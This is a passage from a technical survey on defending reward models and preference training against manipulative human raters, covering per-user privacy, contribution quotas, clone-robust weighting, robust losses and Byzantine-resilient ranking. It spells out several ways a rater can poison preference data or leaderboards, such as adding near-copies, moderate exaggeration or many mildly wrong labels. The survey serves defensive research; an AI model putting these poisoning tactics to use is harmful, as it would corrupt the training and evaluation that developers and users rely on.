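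Randomised response also doesn't change any rater's share of the data. The rater with 5,000 of the 10,000 labels still has half of them after the flips. These methods correct for the flips during training, which restores that rater's original effect on average.

A similar limitation applies to VaultGemma, a language model that Google trained with a guarantee of $\varepsilon \le 2$ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. Sinha and McKenna (2025) explain in *VaultGemma* that the model essentially doesn't know a fact that appeared in only one sequence, but can generally provide a fact that appeared in many sequences. They recommend user-level privacy when a developer can match data to users.

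Research on preferences has been slow to follow this advice. *Differentially Private Preference Data Synthesis for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) observes that many methods protect either the prompts or the labels, but not both. *Differential Privacy Protected Preference Alignment on Survey Derived Data* (2026) found that protecting labels gave a better balance of privacy and usefulness than protecting whole records, but neither approach uses the person as the unit of protection.

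### A private reward model with a guarantee per person

*Towards User-level Private Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) starts by extending randomised response from protecting single labels to protecting all of a person's labels together. To guarantee $\varepsilon$ for someone with $m$ labels, each label needs a guarantee of $\varepsilon/m$, which requires flipping almost half of them. In one of the paper's experiments, 1,800 users supplied 50 labels each. At $\varepsilon = 8$, this approach would flip 46% of the labels, and by the formula for effective sample size, the 90,000 labels would be worth about 570 unflipped ones. At $\varepsilon = 3$, they would be worth about 80.

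Their alternative, AUP-RLHF, averages each user's gradients and then checks whether most of the averages lie within a distance $\tau$ of one another. If they don't, training halts. Otherwise, the algorithm removes outliers and adds noise in proportion to $\tau$. It keeps a user whose average gradient is within $2\tau$ of at least two-thirds of the batch, drops a user whose average is within $2\tau$ of less than half, and decides at random between these limits.

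The advantage comes from averaging each user's $m$ labels. When users' labels come from the same distribution, these averages lie closer together as $m$ grows, so $\tau$ can shrink roughly as $1/\sqrt{m}$. For $n$ users and a reward with $d$ features, the error bound for randomised response increases with $m$, in proportion to $d\sqrt{m}/(\sqrt{n}\,\varepsilon)$. For AUP-RLHF, the part of the error due to privacy decreases with $m$, in proportion to $d^{1.5}/(\sqrt{m}\,n\,\varepsilon)$.

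Zhang and colleagues tested AUP-RLHF on summaries of Reddit posts and on film reviews, where it did better than the other user-level methods. GPT-4 compared each trained model's summaries with those of the same model before preference training. With Gemma-2-2B, a small open model, AUP-RLHF won 39% of comparisons at $\varepsilon = 3$ and 63% at $\varepsilon = 8$. All the private methods scored below 50% at $\varepsilon = 3$, so by this measure preference training made the summaries worse. AUP-RLHF helped at $\varepsilon = 8$, but at that setting the formal guarantee places almost no limit on a single rater's influence.

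The reduction in noise also depends on $\varepsilon$. With 50 labels per user, the noise at $\varepsilon = 8$ was 0.19, compared with 0.75 for ordinary clipping per person. At $\varepsilon = 1$, the two methods had about the same noise (2.43 and 2.40).

Real raters may not agree closely enough for the outlier step to work. Chua and colleagues used emails and book summaries to examine the algorithm that AUP-RLHF builds on. The algorithm needed less noise than ordinary clipping only when $\tau$ was below about a tenth of $C$, and in their data $\tau$ and $C$ were roughly equal. Raters with different values would probably disagree at least as much. Where the step does work, it drops sincere dissenters along with attackers. The experiments also gave every user the same number of labels, so they don't show how the method handles one very prolific rater.

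### Items that only one rater has judged

A limit on a rater's total contribution does not prevent that rater from deciding the score of an answer that nobody else has judged. Suppose one rater compares answer Z with an answer whose score is 0, always picks Z, and makes $k$ such comparisons. With the usual penalty on large scores, here $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}s^2$ for Z's score $s$, the best fit satisfies

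$$k\,\big(1-\sigma(s)\big) = \lambda s.$$

With $\lambda = 0.1$, Z gets a score of 4.67 from fifty labels, 2.82 from five and 1.63 from one. Even a quota of one label therefore leaves Z with a predicted win rate of 84%. Clipping has the same weakness because it shrinks each step towards the rater's preferred score, but no other rater's labels lower Z's score, so the steps accumulate.

Preventing this requires a minimum number of raters per item. Several raters judged each pair in HelpSteer2, and *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) explains that the developers also excluded pairs whose average preference was close to zero. This removes many cases where one changed judgement would reverse the result. However, collecting three judgements per pair instead of one covers a third as many pairs for the same money.

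### Raters who write the prompts or answers

Label counts also don't measure the influence of people who decide what others will judge. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) note in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* that at Anthropic, for example, crowdworkers wrote the questions and could talk to the model about any topic. The paper studies what happens when some answers in the data are near-copies of others.

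Copies matter because standard reward learning ranks answers by their average win rate, and each copy of an answer counts as another opponent. Suppose raters prefer A to B 60% of the time, A to C 75% of the time and B to C 90% of the time. A's average win rate is 67.5% and B's is 65%, so A ranks first. If someone adds a slightly reworded copy of C, and raters feel the same about it as they do about C, A's average rises to 70% but B's rises to 73.3%, so B now ranks first. The ranking changes even though no rater's preferences have, and the person who added the copy need not have submitted any labels.

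Procaccia and colleagues proved that the usual penalised Bradley–Terry fit has this flaw. Their remedy weights each answer by how unusual it is. They represent answers as points in a space where similar answers lie close together, and an answer's weight is the fraction of the space nearer to it than to any other answer in the data. They then weight each comparison by the product of its two answers' weights.

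In their example, the space is a unit square with answers at three corners, $(0,0)$, $(1,0)$ and $(1,1)$, whose weights are 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. Adding an answer at $(0.9, 1)$, a near-copy of the one at $(1,1)$, gives those two a combined weight of 0.42, and the weights at $(0,0)$ and $(1,0)$ fall only slightly, to 0.34 and 0.24. If C and its copy in the earlier example shared C's original weight in this way, A would stay ahead of B.

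Procaccia and colleagues proved that under this weighting, adding a copy of an answer changes every reward by an arbitrarily small amount if the copy is close enough. The proof assumes that raters value similar answers similarly and that the data give the true preference rate for every pair. The second assumption is hard to meet because in practice many answers appear in only one comparison. In a small test, a language model wrote descriptions of Paris and played the part of raters who cared about food, art or romance. Adding near-copies changed the standard method's top-scoring topic from romance to art, while the weighted method's scores stayed about the same. The researchers say the test doesn't show how common such copies are in real data.

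Weighting answers by how unusual they are may also give a lone rater more influence. An answer far from all the others gets a large weight, and often few people have judged answers like it. Someone who wants influence could then write unusual answers instead of copies.

Another approach is to count each comparison against the quotas of everyone who shaped it. Ganesh, McKenna and colleagues (2025) developed this idea in *It's My Data Too* for emails, which can reveal private information about the recipients as well as the sender. For preference data, each comparison would count against both the prompt's writer and the rater. If one person wrote 1,000 prompts and twenty raters labelled 50 each, no rater would exceed a quota of 50, but applying the same quota to the writer would keep only 50 of the 1,000 comparisons.

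Choosing the largest set of records that keeps everyone within their quota is computationally hard when records have several owners. *Scalable contribution bounding to achieve privacy* (Cohen-Addad, Epasto and colleagues, 2025) gives a faster approximate method. In each round, the algorithm lists the records each person would keep within their remaining quota, and keeps a record only if it is on the list of each of its owners.

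### What developers disclose

Little is public about whether AI companies limit how much each rater contributes. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on what they reveal about their models, including the instructions they give to people who produce training data. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025, and training data was among the topics companies revealed least about.

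Slightly more is known about limits on public voting sites. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* reports that Chatbot Arena already had rate limits and checks for malicious users before the paper's researchers began working with the site's developers. In a simulation, roughly a thousand votes could alter the leaderboard. A rate limit slows a voter down but doesn't cap their total, so a patient voter can still accumulate a large share of the votes. Arena, which runs the site, encourages people to keep voting and tells them that the more they vote, the more reliable and representative the leaderboard becomes.

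## Medians, trimmed means and robust training losses

Contribution limits cap how many labels a rater supplies, regardless of which answers those labels favour. Robust statistics instead reduces the influence of data that lie far from the rest. It began with simple problems, such as estimating a typical value from measurements that include a few gross errors. Researchers have since built the same ideas into the losses used to train reward models.

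### Six estimates of a typical score

Huber (1972), in *The 1972 Wald Lecture Robust Statistics*, reviewed three classes of robust estimate and used the influence curve (the influence function defined earlier) as a basic tool for judging them. Hampel (1974), in *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation*, applied the curve to trimmed means and Huber's estimator, among others.

The table compares six estimates. For the last column, we assume that honest scores are spread symmetrically around a centre $\mu$. The notation $\mathrm{clip}_c(r)$ means $r$ limited to the range from $-c$ to $c$.

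| Estimate | How to compute it | Breakdown point | Influence function at score $z$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mean | $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i x_i$ | $1/n$ | $z-\mu$ |
| Median | Take the middle score | About 1/2 | $\mathrm{sign}(z-\mu)\,/\,2f(\mu)$ |
| Trimmed mean | Drop the lowest and highest share $\alpha$ of scores and average the rest | About $\alpha$ | $\mathrm{clip}_q(z-\mu)\,/\,(1-2\alpha)$ |
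| Huber estimator | Find $T$ such that $\sum_i \mathrm{clip}_k(x_i-T)=0$ | About 1/2 | $\mathrm{clip}_k(z-\mu)\,/\,\Pr(\lvert x-\mu\rvert\le k)$ |
| Clipped mean | Limit every score to $\mu \pm c$ and average | None, because it cannot leave the range | $\mathrm{clip}_c(z-\mu)$ |
| Geometric median | Find the $t$ that minimises $\sum_i \lVert x_i-t\rVert$ | About 1/2 | $A^{-1}(z-\mu)\,/\,\lVert z-\mu\rVert$ |

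Here $f(\mu)$ is the density of honest scores at the centre, and $q$ is the distance from the centre to the point where trimming starts. The matrix $A$ depends only on how the honest scores are spread.

Nine of the ten raters from before gave scores from 0.6 to 1.4 and the tenth gave 100, so the mean was 10.9 and the median 1.05. A 10% trimmed mean is also 1.05, a Huber estimator with $k=0.5$ gives about 1.06, and a mean with scores clipped to the range 0 to 2 is 1.10. Like the median, these three estimates stay the same if the tenth rater gives a million instead.

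The trimmed mean discards the tenth rater's score of 100, but that rater still has some influence on it. Trimming removes 100 as the highest score and 0.6 as the lowest, so 1.4 stays in the average. The trimmed mean's influence function therefore levels off at a nonzero constant for extreme scores.

The Huber estimator is a compromise between the mean and the median. Scores within $k$ of the estimate influence it in proportion to their distance, as they would in a mean. Scores further away all have the same strength of influence, as they would in a median. The choice of $k$ also determines how accurate the estimate is when every rater is honest.

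The clipped mean gives the simplest guarantee. If the allowed range has width $w$, replacing a share $\varepsilon$ of the scores moves the mean by at most $\varepsilon w$. For example, one rater out of ten can move it by at most 0.2 when the range is 0 to 2. However, someone has to choose the range in advance, and clipping also reduces the influence of honest scores outside it.

The geometric median extends the median to raters who each supply a list of numbers, such as the weights of a reward or a gradient computed from their labels. Each rater pulls the estimate towards their list with a force of size 1, so they can choose the direction of the pull but can't strengthen it by supplying more extreme numbers. The estimate settles where these forces cancel.

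### When extreme scores stop counting

In every row of the table except the first, the influence function is bounded, so an extreme score has limited influence. Some estimates go further and give a sufficiently extreme score no influence at all. Statisticians call these estimates redescending, because the influence rises with distance at first and then falls back to zero. A standard example is Tukey's biweight, which solves $\sum_i \psi(x_i-T)=0$ with

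$$\psi(r) = r\,\big(1-(r/c)^2\big)^2 \ \text{ for } |r|\le c, \qquad \psi(r)=0 \ \text{ otherwise.}$$

With $c=2$, a score of 100 from the tenth rater leaves the estimate at exactly 1.0, while a score of 2.0 raises it to 1.07. A manipulative rater therefore gains most from a moderate exaggeration.

A drawback of redescending estimates is that their equation can have several solutions. If five raters score an answer 0 and four score it 10, both 0 and 10 solve the biweight equation, and the result depends on where the computation starts. At either solution, the raters who gave the other score have no influence.

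In ordinary reward training, each label's pull is $1-\sigma(d)$, where $d$ is the reward gap in the label's favour, so the pull is always below 1. For labels that strongly contradict the reward, robust training losses either lower this limit or make the pull fall back to zero.

### R3M: an error term for every comparison

Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, introduced a method called R3M that gives each comparison $i$ its own error term $\delta_i$. Training chooses the reward and the error terms together to minimise

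$$\sum_i \Big[\log\big(1+e^{-(d_i+\delta_i)}\big) + \lambda\,|\delta_i|\Big],$$

where $d_i$ is the reward gap in favour of comparison $i$'s label. A positive error term accounts for a label that contradicts the reward without changing the reward itself. The penalty $\lambda$ makes error terms costly, so most of them stay at zero.

For a fixed reward, the best error term has a simple formula:

$$\delta_i = \max\big(0,\ \ln(1/\lambda - 1) - d_i\big).$$

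Substituting this back into the loss makes the pull of each label the smaller of $1-\sigma(d_i)$ and $\lambda$. With $\lambda=0.6$, a label that contradicts a reward gap of 3 pulls with strength 0.6 instead of 0.95, while a label that contradicts a gap of 0.2 still pulls with its usual 0.55. Like a Huber estimator, R3M therefore limits the effect of a clearly wrong label but never reduces it to zero.

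Bukharin and colleagues also proved a bound on the squared error of the learned reward. With $s$ corrupted labels among $n$, and $m$ possible combinations of prompt and answer, the bound is proportional to

$$\frac{4s}{n} + \frac{C_0\,m}{n}$$

for some constant $C_0$. The second term is the error that would arise even with clean data. The first is proportional to the corrupted share, so it vanishes in large datasets only if the number of corrupted labels grows more slowly than the dataset. A rater who supplies a steady 1% of a growing dataset does not meet that condition.

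The theorem's proof uses a penalty equivalent to $\lambda=1$ in the loss above. A label's pull is always less than 1, so at that setting every error term is zero and R3M is the same as ordinary training. The theorem therefore doesn't show that R3M improves on ordinary training, and evidence of any advantage at smaller values of $\lambda$ has to come from experiments.

In simulated robot control, Bukharin and colleagues generated labels from a known reward and corrupted them in several ways. They measured each robot's return as a fraction of the return from training on the true reward. On a task with a four-legged robot, R3M scored 0.92, 0.85 and 0.66 as the labels became more random across three noise levels, while ordinary training scored 0.79, 0.67 and 0.53.

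R3M helped much less when the team flipped the labels on the pairs whose true rewards differed most. With about 25% of labels flipped this way, ordinary training scored 0.09, 0.21 and 0.08 on three tasks, and R3M scored 0.21, 0.26 and 0.16. Lowering the limit on each label's influence was not enough when so many labels were clearly wrong. With about 6% flipped, R3M scored slightly lower than ordinary training on one task (0.90 against 0.94).

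The language experiments applied R3M to DPO training of Llama-2 7B, an open language model. Claude 3 Sonnet, another language model, compared the trained model's answers with those Llama-2 gave before preference training. R3M raised the win rate from 57.2% to 63.5% in dialogue and from 60.0% to 62.3% in summarisation. These gains are modest, and the uncertainty in dialogue was three to four points for each method. An existing alternative, SLiC-HF, won 62.6% in dialogue, and filtering the data won 63.2% in summarisation but needed twice as much training as R3M.

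### Discarding the comparisons that fit worst

Another approach removes suspicious comparisons completely. Trimmed likelihood assumes that at most a share $\varepsilon$ of the $N$ comparisons is corrupt, and looks for the reward that best fits some subset containing the rest:

$$\max_{\theta}\ \max_{|S|=(1-\varepsilon)N}\ \sum_{i\in S}\log\sigma\big(d_i(\theta)\big).$$

Trying every subset would take too long, so the usual algorithm alternates between two steps:

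1. With the reward fixed, keep the share $1-\varepsilon$ of comparisons whose labels it predicts best.
2. Refit the reward to those comparisons.

The algorithm stops when the fit barely improves. The subset it finds may not be the best possible, but Awasthi, Kong and colleagues (2022) proved in *Trimmed Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Robust Learning in Generalized Linear Models* that the resulting error is bounded. For a Bradley–Terry model with a linear reward, the error in the fitted weights is at most of order $\varepsilon\log(1/\varepsilon)$. This is close to optimal, since no method can guarantee an error smaller than order $\varepsilon$. The proof requires a small $\varepsilon$, plenty of data, and features that rarely take extreme values.

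*Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2024) used this method as the first stage of a full RLHF procedure. It assumes an attacker who can inspect the dataset and then change both the answers and the labels in any $\varepsilon N$ comparisons. After fitting a reward by trimmed likelihood, two of the paper's three algorithms build a set of rewards that remain plausible given the possible corruption, then search for a policy that does well even under the least favourable reward in that set. This prevents training from exploiting a high reward that rests on weak evidence.

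The same amount of corruption can do much more damage to the resulting policy when the data cover the possible differences between answers poorly. If the comparisons vary in every direction of the feature space, the loss is almost proportional to $\varepsilon$. Under weaker conditions, Mandal and colleagues proved bounds proportional to $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ or $\varepsilon^{1/4}$. For 1% corruption, these factors are 0.01, 0.1 and 0.32, before multiplying by constants that depend on the problem.

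The developer must also supply a value of $\varepsilon$ for the guarantees to hold. Corrupted comparisons can stay in the data if this value is too low, and if it is too high, the algorithm discards honest comparisons, starting with those that disagree with the fitted reward.

This theory does not cover neural reward models. In *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback*, Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2026) extended the approach to several interacting agents but kept the rewards linear. They said they knew of no corruption-robust likelihood method beyond generalised linear models, the family that includes linear Bradley–Terry rewards. Mandal and colleagues ran only preliminary simulations in a grid world and left tests on language models to future work.

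Trimming also offers little protection on subjects that few people have rated, because the reward tends to fit whatever labels exist there. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (Ni and Lai, 2026) gives a comparison less weight when earlier comparisons barely covered the kind of difference it tests. The algorithm sets the weight before it receives the label, so an attacker can't change the weight by choosing a different label. The loss caused by flipped labels grows in proportion to $C$, the maximum number of labels an attacker flips. The developer has to supply $C$, and because it counts labels rather than raters, one prolific rater can account for all $C$ flips even when $C$ is large.

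### Hölder-DPO: making clearly wrong labels fade out

DPO's loss has the same form as the Bradley–Terry loss, so the gradient from one label, taken with respect to the difference in reward between the two answers, never exceeds 1 in size. A flipped label comes close to that limit when the model is already confident in the correct answer, so its influence is greatest where the mistake is most obvious.

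Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne (2025), in *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment*, proved that several variants of DPO share this weakness. Three of them, cDPO, R-DPO and Dr. DPO, were designed for noisy labels, but they bound the influence without bringing it to zero. The influence is unbounded under another variant, IPO.

Hölder-DPO changes how training measures the mismatch between the model and the data. Ordinary DPO in effect minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which penalises a model heavily for giving an observed label a very low probability. Hölder-DPO uses a different divergence, which multiplies each label's influence by $\sigma(d)^{\gamma}$, the model's probability for the label raised to a power $\gamma$ that the developer chooses. When the model gives a label a probability near zero, this factor is also near zero.

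In practice, Fujisawa and colleagues minimise an approximation, which for each comparison is

$$\ell(d) = -(1+\gamma)\,\sigma(d)^{\gamma} + \gamma\,\sigma(d)^{1+\gamma}.$$

Differentiating this gives a pull proportional to $\sigma(d)^{\gamma}\big(1-\sigma(d)\big)^2$. The next table shows the pull under each of the three losses as a percentage of the strongest pull possible under that loss.

| Reward gap in favour of the label | DPO | R3M, $\lambda=0.6$ | Hölder-DPO, $\gamma=2$ |
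| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| +1 (label agrees with the reward) | 27% | 45% | 62% |
| 0 (tie) | 50% | 83% | 100% |
| −1 (label mildly contradicts it) | 73% | 100% | 62% |
| −3 | 95% | 100% | 3% |
| −6 (label flatly contradicts it) | Nearly 100% | 100% | 0.01% |

In Hölder-DPO, labels that flatly contradict the model have almost no influence, and labels on near-ties have the most. This fits the assumption behind its robustness to heavy corruption, that an accurate model would give flipped labels negligible probability. The assumption is reasonable for random errors on clear-cut pairs but fails if a rater mislabels pairs that honest raters find close.

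The same mechanism lets the method estimate how many labels are wrong. Flipped labels have little influence on training, so the model in effect fits only the clean share of the data, and an additional scaling parameter estimates the size of that share. The method then flags the labels to which the trained model gives the lowest probability.

Fujisawa and colleagues first tested this on film-review texts, where a separate sentiment model supplied the correct preferences. They flipped between 10% and 40% of the labels in 10,000 training pairs. Hölder-DPO earned a higher average reward than the other methods throughout. Its estimate of the flipped share was accurate up to 20% but too low above that. With 40% flipped and $\gamma=2$, it estimated 24%, and 93% of the labels it flagged were wrong. Raising $\gamma$ to 6 brought the estimate to 41%, but only 83% of the flagged labels were wrong.

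The advantage also appeared in larger models trained on a multilingual dialogue dataset with 40% of its labels flipped. GPT-4 compared each model's answers with the dataset's preferred answers.

| Method | Ministral-8B win rate | NeMo-12B win rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DPO | 58.0% | 60.2% |
| R-DPO | 57.4% | 59.9% |
| Dr. DPO | 60.6% | 62.0% |
| Hölder-DPO | 63.1% | 64.7% |

All these tests flipped labels at random. In the film-review test, the team had also removed pairs with similar sentiment scores, which are the pairs that should give Hölder-DPO the most trouble. The results are good evidence that the method handles scattered mistakes on clear pairs, but they provide little evidence of how it handles a rater who chooses which pairs to mislabel.

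Results on real data are harder to interpret because nobody knows which labels are wrong. Fujisawa and colleagues estimated that about 25% of the labels in Anthropic HH, a widely used dialogue dataset, were noise. R3M gave non-zero error terms to only 1.2% of its comparisons. Each figure depends on the method's settings and its definition of an outlier, so neither is a reliable estimate of how many labels are wrong.

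Removing the labels that Hölder-DPO flagged in Anthropic HH improved the GPT-4 win rate of every method tested. Manual inspection showed that many of the removed examples involved harmful requests where both answers gave information that a model should have withheld. Raters had ranked these pairs inconsistently. Some may have been careless, while others may have disagreed about which answer was worse. The higher win rates show that GPT-4 rated the models' answers higher after the labels were removed, but they don't show whether those labels were mistakes.

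### Trust weights that can be negative

The losses so far do not depend on who supplied each label. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues, 2026) presents TriTrust, a method that learns a trust weight $\alpha_k$ for each rater $k$ together with a single reward $R$ shared by all raters. The weights work like the rater reliabilities described earlier, so rater $k$ prefers $y$ to $y'$ with probability $\sigma\big(\alpha_k\,(R(y)-R(y'))\big)$.

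During training, a rater's trust rises when their labels agree with the current reward and falls when they disagree. When trust is near zero, the rater's labels have almost no effect on training. Negative trust inverts the labels, so those from a rater who reliably picks the worse answer become useful evidence for the better one. The method rescales the trust values so that the largest has size 1, which prevents any rater's trust from growing indefinitely.

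Reversing the sign of the reward and of every trust weight leaves all the model's probabilities unchanged. The data therefore fit equally well if the reward is right and the adversaries are lying, or if the reward is reversed and the honest raters are lying, and more labels of the same kind cannot resolve this ambiguity.

Hosseini and colleagues rely on the majority to choose the right version. They start with a reward of zero and equal trust, so the first training step is an ordinary fit that follows the larger side. Later steps increase trust in that side and reduce or reverse trust in the other. In simulations with four raters, each labelling 256 pairs, they ran each mixture 200 times:

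| Raters | Correct reward, starting from zero | Correct reward, large random start |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 reliable, 1 random | 100% | 18% |
| 3 reliable, 1 adversarial | 100% | 36% |
| 1 reliable, 3 adversarial | 0% | 62.5% |

With ten raters, the method found the correct reward in about 99% of runs when reliable raters outnumbered adversarial ones, but performed close to chance when the two groups were the same size.

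They then used TriTrust to train simulated robots. On a task of sweeping an object into a hole, one of four raters always gave preferences opposite to the true reward. TriTrust succeeded about 85% of the time, compared with 100% for training on the true reward. Ordinary preference learning stayed near zero, and RIME, a method that filters suspicious comparisons, reached about half of TriTrust's rate. On a running task, TriTrust earned a return of about 800, and the best alternative earned 570.

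Inversion can make an adversary more useful than a rater who answers at random. On a walking task with 500 comparisons, the average return was 533 with two reliable raters, two random ones and one adversary. Replacing the adversary with a third random rater reduced it to 263. The advantage held on average across several pairs of mixtures but had disappeared by 3,000 comparisons.

Every rater in these experiments was simulated and behaved in a fixed way. When an adversary lied only some of the time, TriTrust reduced its trust in that rater to near zero or slightly above it and didn't invert the labels. A more selective rater could keep much more trust. Suppose honest raters agree with the reward on 95% of their labels. Another rater does the same on most topics but reverses every answer on one topic, which makes up a tenth of their work. Their overall agreement is 86%. If all reward gaps are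 equal, the model gives them about 62% of an honest rater's trust, even on the topic where they lie.

The theory also requires raters to overlap in the comparisons they judge. Hosseini and colleagues proved that if shared comparisons link all the raters, the data determine the reward and the trust weights, apart from shifts, scale and the choice of sign. In their robot experiments, however, every rater judged a separate set of pairs. The shared neural network still connected the raters in practice, but the proof doesn't cover that case, or reward datasets with one judgement per pair.

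As with negative reliabilities, TriTrust can treat a sincere minority's labels as evidence for the majority's preference. Members of that minority would then do better to submit no labels, whereas an ordinary cap would only have reduced their influence.

### Many mildly wrong labels

R3M, trimmed likelihood and Hölder-DPO all evaluate each comparison separately. A rater can therefore evade them by supplying many labels that are each only slightly implausible.

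Suppose 20 raters each judge 50 pairs of medical answers, and each pair has one cautious and one bold answer. They choose the cautious answer 55% of the time, so there are 550 labels for cautious answers and 450 for bold ones. Another rater judges 184 such pairs, the average number per rater in MultiPref, and always chooses the bold answer. For simplicity, the difference in reward between the bold and cautious answers is the same for every pair.

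| Training method | Gap without the extra rater, bold minus cautious | Gap with the extra rater |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary training | −0.20 | +0.14 |
| R3M, $\lambda=0.6$ | −0.20 | +0.14 |
| Trimmed likelihood, $\varepsilon=5\%$ | −0.32 | +0.26 |
| Hölder-DPO, $\gamma=2$ | Keeps moving towards cautious | Keeps moving towards bold |
| Ordinary training, quota of 50 | −0.20 | −0.10 |
| Trimmed likelihood, quota of 50 | −0.32 | −0.21 |

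R3M makes no difference because no label contradicts the reward strongly enough to reach R3M's limit. The reward learned from the first 20 raters gives each of the extra rater's labels a 45% probability, so none of them looks like an error.

Trimmed likelihood increases the extra rater's influence. Once bold answers are ahead, the labels favoring caution fit worst, so the algorithm discards 59 honest labels. Hölder-DPO has a similar problem. With $\gamma=2$, opposing labels have equally strong effects at any reward gap, so the side with more labels gets ahead and its lead keeps growing until training stops.

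TriTrust does assign trust to whole raters, but its result depends on how training samples the data. If training draws labels at random, the extra rater's 184 labels put bold answers ahead at the start. That rater then agrees with the reward every time and gets the most trust. If training draws a rater first and then one of their labels, 52% of the draws favour cautious answers. The reward then starts out favouring caution, and TriTrust inverts the extra rater's labels.

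The extra rater supplied 15.5% of all the labels, more than the 5% that trimmed likelihood allowed for. A quota of 50 labels lowers that share to 4.8%, so the assumption holds again and cautious answers stay ahead. More generally, if each rater can supply at most $q$ of the $N$ labels, a robust loss designed for a corrupted share $\varepsilon$ limits the damage from up to $\varepsilon N/q$ bad raters. In this example, even with the quota, two raters who always choose the bold answer would produce a tie under ordinary training, and a third would put bold answers ahead.

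## Byzantine-resilient voting and ranking

Trimmed likelihood assumes that only a limited share of the labels is corrupt, but one prolific rater can supply that whole share. Research on Byzantine resilience instead assumes a limited number of bad raters, who may do anything.

### The Byzantine fault model

Marshall Pease, Robert Shostak and Leslie Lamport introduced this assumption in the early 1980s in work on unreliable computers, which they compared to generals trying to agree on a plan by messenger when some of them are traitors. *Byzantine Preferential Voting* (Melnyk, Wang and Wattenhofer, 2018) recounts an early result that three participants cannot reach agreement if one of them is Byzantine, meaning that it may behave in any way. In general, agreement requires that fewer than a third of the participants be Byzantine. The limit is this low because a traitor can send different messages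 to different generals. A developer who collects all the labels in one place avoids that problem, and many of the methods below then tolerate any Byzantine share under one half.

*Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) applied the Byzantine model to training. Its Byzantine participants know the rule that combines everyone's submissions, see what the others have submitted, and can work together. Few real raters know this much, but the assumption is useful because a guarantee that holds against such an adversary also holds against carelessness, malice and strategic misreporting, without a separate model of each.

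Blanchard and colleagues proved that under these conditions a single Byzantine participant can set an average, or any other weighted sum whose weights are all nonzero, to any value. In the earlier example, nine raters' scores add up to 9. A tenth rater who knows this can make the average 5 by submitting 41.

Under a typical guarantee in this field, the output stays within a stated distance of the answer the honest raters alone would have produced, as long as fewer than a stated fraction of raters are Byzantine. A breakdown point gives only the fraction and requires only that the error be finite.

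### Byzantine Spectral Ranking

Datar, Rajkumar and Augustine (2022) derived such a guarantee for pairwise comparisons in *Byzantine Spectral Ranking*. Of $K$ raters, $F$ are Byzantine. The honest raters all follow the same Bradley–Terry model, in which each item $i$ has a positive weight $w_i$ (the exponential of its score) and a rater prefers $i$ to $j$ with probability $w_i/(w_i+w_j)$. The Byzantine raters know the weights, the honest votes and the algorithm.

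Rank-Centrality, the standard method they set out to repair, treats the comparisons as a random walk. A walker at one item picks one of its opponents at random and moves there with probability equal to the share of comparisons between the two that the opponent won. Over a long walk, the time spent on each item is proportional to its weight. Such methods are called spectral because they compute these proportions as an eigenvector of a matrix.

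With honest raters, the error in the estimated weights shrinks towards zero as the data grow. If a fixed share of raters always votes for the worse item, some error remains however many votes are collected. Suppose A has weight 3 and B has weight 1, so honest raters choose A 75% of the time. If 20% of raters always choose B, A wins only 60% of comparisons, and its estimated weight falls from 3 times B's to 1.5 times. If a third of raters always choose B, A and B tie.

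A single vote reveals little about the person who cast it, because an honest rater also picks B a quarter of the time. Datar and colleagues therefore examine all of a rater's votes about one item together:

1. For each item, pick $k$ raters at random and ask each of them to compare it with the same list of opponents.
2. Split the opponents into two groups. For each rater, count the item's wins against the first group and subtract its wins against the second.
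3. Flag the raters whose result is far from the median.
4. If the number of flagged raters reaches a set limit, drop their votes on this item.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for every possible split, and then run Rank-Centrality on the remaining votes.

The splits detect raters who would pass a simple count of wins. Suppose an item has 20 opponents and honest raters choose it half the time against each. A rater who always chooses it against the first ten opponents and never against the last ten gives it ten wins, which is the honest average. Subtracting the wins against the last ten from the wins against the first ten gives 10 for this rater, while honest raters average 0 with a standard deviation of 2.2.

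Twenty opponents can be split in about a million ways. A faster version divides them into small buckets and checks the splits within each bucket separately, so two buckets of ten need only 2,048 checks. Neither version is meant to identify every Byzantine rater. If only a few raters stand out, both versions keep their votes, because a few votes can't distort the ranking much.

The method tolerates any Byzantine share below one half. Datar and colleagues also proved that, with high probability, the faster version's relative error in the weights is at most $480\,b^{5/2}$ times the larger of $(\log n)/k$ and $\sqrt{(\log\log n)/\log n}$, where $n$ is the number of items and $b$ is the ratio of the largest weight to the smallest. This bound goes to zero as $n$ and $k$ grow, but extremely slowly. For 1,000 items with nearly equal weights it is about 250, while an algorithm that returned zero for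 every weight would have a relative error of 1. With 1,000 items and a quarter of the raters Byzantine, the theorem also requires at least 1,000 raters on each pair, whereas HelpSteer2 had three to five.

The theorem is therefore evidence that filtering can work in principle, but the evidence that it works in practice comes from the experiments. Datar and colleagues calculate that with the thresholds from their proof, the faster version would remove no raters unless the list had at least about $10^{21}$ items, so they used lower thresholds. In simulations with 200 items and 100 votes per pair, Rank-Centrality's ranking was close to random once about 30% of raters voted for the worse item every time. The most effective attack on the new method was for all Byzantine raters to vote according to one arbitrary fixed order, but its error was still about half that of Rank-Centrality.

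They also used real rankings of ten kinds of sushi by 5,000 people, and replaced some of these people with simulated attackers. The filter reduced the error in most cases but improved the order of the items only slightly, partly because five of the kinds were almost equally popular. They chose complete rankings because most comparison datasets don't record who voted and don't include one person's comparisons of an item with all its opponents.

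No algorithm can do the same when half or more of the raters are Byzantine. Suppose half the raters vote according to one set of weights and half according to a very different set. The votes would be identical whichever half was honest. An algorithm that succeeded more than half the time in each case would sometimes have to return weights close to both sets, which is impossible.

### Byzantine voters who submit rankings

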